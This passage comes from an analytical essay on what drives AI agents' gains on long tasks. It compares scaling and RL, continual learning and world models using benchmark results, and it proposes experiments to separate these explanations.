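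Progress has still been quick. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with very good results after five attempts. Language models may yet learn to load a dishwasher through more of their current training, and their failures so far don't show that a JEPA would do better. V-JEPA 2 moved single objects with an arm bolted in place, a much easier job than the humanoid's. Specialized policies lead in RoboColiseum, which is evidence that training on robot actions helps, but that training could produce either a separate predictor or a better direct policy.

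In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If robots continue to need such a controller, the claim that no new architecture is necessary will be wrong for physical work, because the controller is an additional network with a different function. The claim could still be right for software, where the agent's commands already do exactly what they specify.

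## Tests that could separate the explanations

The leading developers changed model size, RL, data, thinking time and harnesses together and disclosed little about each. Outsiders can therefore see that agents became more reliable on long tasks, but can't easily tell which of these changes caused it.

### One line, two possible causes

Suppose a developer releases four models, doubling the size and quadrupling the RL compute each time.

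| Release | Relative size | Relative RL compute | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 270 minutes |

These figures perfectly fit a rule that the horizon triples with each doubling of size, but they also fit a rule that it triples with each quadrupling of RL. More generally, if the horizon is proportional to size^*a* × RL^*b*, every pair of exponents with *a* + 2*b* = 1.58 fits. More releases that increase size and RL on the same schedule wouldn't show which pair is right.

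Testing a fifth model, the same size as the fourth but with four times the RL, would help separate the explanations. The size rule predicts a horizon of 270 minutes, the RL rule predicts 810, and an even split between them predicts 468. Measurement error could still make the result inconclusive. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about half the estimate to a little over twice, and an interval that wide around 468 minutes would include both of the other predictions.

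The categories also overlap. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) follows a model whose pretraining has five stages. The third stage both adds transcripts that resemble an agent's work and lengthens the context to 32,000 tokens. A gain at that stage is credited to pretraining, though it may come from the kind of data people associate with RL or from the longer context.

### What each explanation predicts

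Six experiments could do better than a trend line because each changes one factor on purpose.

| Test | Larger models and more RL | Learning after training | World models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More RL on one open base model | Longer tasks, including in new settings | Longer tasks, but no faster learning of a new job | Longer tasks only in situations like those in training |
| Old and new models in old and new harnesses | The model matters most | Memory in the harness matters more as experience builds up | Planning aids in the harness help even new models |
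| Equal step counts in familiar and unfamiliar environments | The gap shrinks with each generation | The gap closes only if weights change | The gap stays until the agent can predict what its actions do |
| Hazard rate over a run of weeks | Low, and no higher late than early | Rises as lessons outgrow the notes | Rises when the environment changes |
| The same tasks with and without resets | Earlier experience helps, even with fixed weights | Saved text soon stops helping | Experience helps if it reveals how the environment works |
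| An added component at equal compute | No better than more training or thinking | Weight updates win | A separate predictor wins |

### More RL on the same open model

The ideal experiment would fix the base model, data and harness, multiply the RL compute several times, and measure how long a task the agent can complete. Khatri and colleagues varied the compute this way but measured scores on single-turn problems. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion weights on 15,000 terminal tasks and tested it on tasks of different lengths.

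| Stage | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1, hard tasks | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.8% | 20% | 18.9 |
| After imitation | 49.4% | 30% | 23.6 |
| After RL | 64.0% | 33% | 27.9 |

RL helped on the longer tasks too, though it added only three points on the hard ones. If all the Terminal-Bench tasks were equally long, going from 49.4% to 64.0% would require the rate of unrepaired errors to fall by a little over a third. That is a useful gain from one training run, but far smaller than the hundredfold fall that METR's horizons imply. Some of the gain may also come from persistence or familiarity, since the agent took three times as many turns after RL and had practised in the test's harness.

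Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, give a formula for the cost. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to decide which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules. If *D* is the depth of the proof and *T* the number of RL steps needed to reach 90% accuracy, then

*T* ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 when the rules were simple if-then statements and 2.60 in the richest logic. Doubling the proof depth therefore took about twice as much training in the simplest case and six times as much in the richest. If the formula held far beyond the tested depths, proofs a hundred times as deep would take about 126 times as many training steps in the simplest logic and about 158,000 times as many in the richest. RL can therefore lengthen chains of reasoning without a new architecture, but the amount of training required may range from reasonable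 to wholly impractical.

What the models learned also carried over less well to longer tasks. In the richest logic, even the models trained on the deepest proofs performed close to chance on proofs about three times as deep. *R-Horizon* (2025) found that RL on mathematics raised accuracy by 36.6% on single competition problems but by only 9.1% on linked pairs. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model that had learned four-step tasks perfectly by imitation completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. After training directly on sixteen-step tasks, it chose the right action 99.4% of the time.

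These results count against the idea that better single steps are enough, but not against a scaling explanation in which developers also train on long tasks. That explanation would be weakened if no amount of RL helped beyond a certain task length, even though the steps were no harder. It would count against the critics if RL on a fixed model kept increasing the length of tasks it could complete in environments unlike any in training. Yang and colleagues kept their test tasks out of the training set, but both sets consist of terminal work, so their experiment provides little evidence about this.

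### Old and new models in old and new harnesses

Public leaderboards contain hundreds of combinations of model and harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a statistical model in which the log-odds of solving a task are the sum of a model effect, a harness effect and an effect specific to the combination, minus the task's difficulty. The table shows how much of the variation in ability comes from each of the three effects.

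| Runs included | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 where models and harnesses cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 98 where models and harnesses cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one harness, which makes the effects of model and harness almost impossible to separate. The second row uses only ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. Both rows give shares of variance, which squares differences, so an 81% share against 14% means that models typically differ about two and a half times as much as harnesses do.

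*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores that come close to the old-and-new comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of SWE-bench tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. High scores have less room to differ, but the spread is also narrower in odds. The older model's odds of success were 2.3 times as high with the best harness as with the worst, while the newer models' odds were 1.3 times as high.

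*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that newer models may need less from a harness because they learned in training to search for the next thing to try, recover from a failed step and decide when to stop. If so, a crossed comparison counts techniques that engineers first developed in harnesses as improvements in the model. Training can also bias the comparison against a new model, which may look weaker than it is when tested in an old harness. Every fine-tuned model in *DCAS* (2026) did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in.

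Small samples are another problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 percentage points, or four of 15 tasks, each attempted once.

Bulut warns that none of the effects he reports is causal, because teams choose a model and a harness together. Even a perfect experiment would mainly measure how much the harness contributes, because "the model" combines size, data, RL and any world model its developer hadn't disclosed.

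### The same number of steps somewhere unfamiliar

One test would give an agent two jobs that each take 200 actions, one in an ordinary code project and the other in a system with invented commands and rules. Supporters of the world-model explanation expect the agent to do much worse on the second job, and they don't expect more of the usual training to close the gap. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is evidence against that prediction, but nobody has compared those games with familiar tasks of the same length.

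The harness must not contain knowledge specific to one environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) meets this requirement by running each version of its agent unchanged in every environment, with no further training.

Feedback is harder to equalize. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined what happened after an agent's first mistake. On software repairs, agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. On general terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Failure in an unfamiliar environment with poor error messages could therefore look like evidence of a missing world model when the agent only lacked a warning about its mistake. The two jobs would need equally informative error messages, and the invented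 one would have to be new enough that no similar system appeared in training.

### Does the hazard rate rise during a run?

METR's curves describe the course of a single run only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple calculations, where a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

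A better test would use the same task throughout, with steps of similar difficulty early and late, and record at fixed points whether each run is still on track.

Studies of real runs provide some of the data these tests need. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, people labelled the steps of more than 2,400 software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect.

| Previous step | Next step wrong, software repairs | Next step wrong, terminal tasks |
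|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

An agent may go wrong more often after a wrong step than after a correct one because mistakes cause more mistakes, but differences between runs could produce the same pattern. Suppose 4% of runs get 65% of their steps wrong, the rest get 2% wrong, and no step affects the next. The step after a wrong one would still be wrong about 38% of the time, compared with 3% after a correct one, because most wrong steps occur in the bad runs.

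*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, controlling for model and task, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain that, so some of the clustering probably arises within a run.

The same studies show that agents rarely recover from mistakes without help. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, runs that made a first mistake went on to succeed only 30.5% of the time. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined computer workflows of more than 60 steps, where high-level mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Models of every size were poor at recovering by themselves. If that remains true of newer models, increasing size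 may reduce new errors without improving recovery much, and the scaling explanation would depend more on RL that rewards repairs.

Agents' scores generally don't fall over runs of a few hours. Across 693 runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, and only 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint. But a score can rise while the agent makes mistakes that matter later, and the continual-learning prediction concerns weeks or months. If strong agents with good notes kept a constant hazard rate for that long, it would be hard to argue that their weights have to change. A rising rate would be ambiguous, because a poor memory system would also cause one.

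### Keeping experience, changing weights or adding a world model

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a model with 9 billion weights four series of 21 to 44 tasks. Each series took place in one environment, such as a code project or database. The agent started every task afresh, kept transcripts of earlier attempts in its context, updated its weights by RL on those attempts, or did both. The score counts only its first round of attempts at each task, before it could learn from that task.

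| What the agent keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates | 37.0% |
| Transcripts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The third row is evidence against the claim that an agent with fixed weights can't learn a workplace. Froger and colleagues, however, found no such gain in accuracy when agents worked through a long session. One likely reason for the difference is that the best method here kept only successful attempts, with the grader's feedback, while Froger's agents kept their whole history, including careless shortcuts.

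Adding weight updates to the best transcripts gained only 2.2 points, not much more than the statistical error. On the database tasks, however, agents with transcripts increasingly submitted answers without querying the database first, and adding RL updates reversed this. The database series was also the longest, and the only one where weight updates alone did as well as transcripts alone, at about 33% each. Weight updates may become more useful once experience no longer fits in the context, but a series of 44 tasks is too short to establish that.

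The type of update also matters. Self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra information, lowered average success to 27.1%. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several families of methods and found that online RL worked best when facts had changed, though unreliable rewards disrupted it. Compressing the context made agents cheaper to run but barely improved their ability to learn new tasks.

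None of these comparisons used equal compute. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave every method the same limits per attempt, but updating weights takes extra compute. A fair test would let the agent with fixed weights use that much extra compute for thinking or further attempts. The case for continual learning would be strong if weight updates still did better, by a margin that grew over hundreds of related tasks, and weak if the agent with good notes did as well throughout.

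The world-model half of the test is further from an answer. Schema's gains on ARC-AGI-3 came with other changes to the harness, so they don't show how much a world model helps. To support LeCun's view, an agent with a separately trained predictor would have to outperform the same agent without one, given an equal budget for thinking, on work whose rules nobody can write as a program. The predictor's training and any extra data it received would have to count towards that budget, because otherwise a win might only show that more data helps.

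### Is judgment missing or just undertrained?

METR's weaker results on judgment tasks have two possible explanations. Language models may lack something these tasks require, either lasting experience or the ability to foresee consequences. Alternatively, developers may have applied RL least to tasks where a program can't compute the reward.

*Locating Hidden Failures* contains a small experiment that favors the undertraining explanation. Finding the step where a long run first went wrong takes judgment, and the best of six leading models found it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The researchers then trained Scout, an ordinary language model with 4 billion weights, on about 1,900 labelled runs, first by imitation and then by RL. Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models, even in scientific work that its training didn't include. Letting Scout choose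 among an agent's attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%.

Agents had lacked this kind of judgment because they had not been trained in it. But the training method depended on people who could agree where a run had gone wrong, and nobody can label the choice of a research program that way until years later.

The trend in the gap between checkable work and work that needs judgment should be informative, but it is easy to misread, because a constant ratio between the two horizons is compatible with a delay and doesn't indicate a barrier. Suppose agents have a 24-hour horizon on checkable work and a one-hour horizon on judgment work, and both double every four months. The ratio stays at 24 to 1, but agents still reach a 24-hour horizon on judgment work about 18 months later.

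If undertraining explains the gap, it should narrow first in fields where developers find a way to reward good judgment. If it also narrows where they haven't, skills are transferring, which would support the scaling explanation even more strongly. If missing machinery explains the gap, the judgment horizon should level off or fall ever further behind, despite heavy training on work that requires judgment. If the lack of continual learning explains it, an agent whose weights have changed during six months in one workplace should show better judgment there than a new agent that reads the same notes.

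All of these comparisons need equally well-specified tasks, because vague instructions and disagreement among graders also lower scores. One useful control would be to give an agent software tasks with hidden tests and vary only whether it can run its own tests. That would measure how much feedback helps during the work, separately from how much it helped during training.

### Claims that no result could refute

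Richens and colleagues' theorem could lead supporters to claim that any agent that succeeds must have an implicit world model. No experiment could count against this claim if they also took every failure to show that the agent lacked a real one. They could make the claim testable by stating in advance what the world model must predict, such as the effect of an action after an unexpected change, and how success should depend on that prediction. LeCun's proposal is easier to test, because experiments can measure whether a separate predictor beats the alternatives when given the same resources.

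The scaling explanation is equally hard to disprove if every failure is taken to show that the model needed more compute or better training tasks. The claim that enough RL will fix a failure can be tested only if it specifies how much is enough. A formula like Wang and colleagues' does this by estimating how much training is needed to double the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and a developer can then check whether that much training works. The claim also becomes untestable if "scaling" includes every new training method that succeeds.

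A testable version of the claim that agents can't really learn on the job would name a job, a length of time, the notes the agent may keep and the human employee it has to match. The claim can't be refuted if every success with notes counts as mere lookup, and it is trivially false if any saved file counts as learning.

The claim of "no new architecture" can also be read strictly or loosely, so it is worth testing only if its supporters say beforehand which change would prove them wrong. One example is adding a separate predictor that agents need to complete six months of work.
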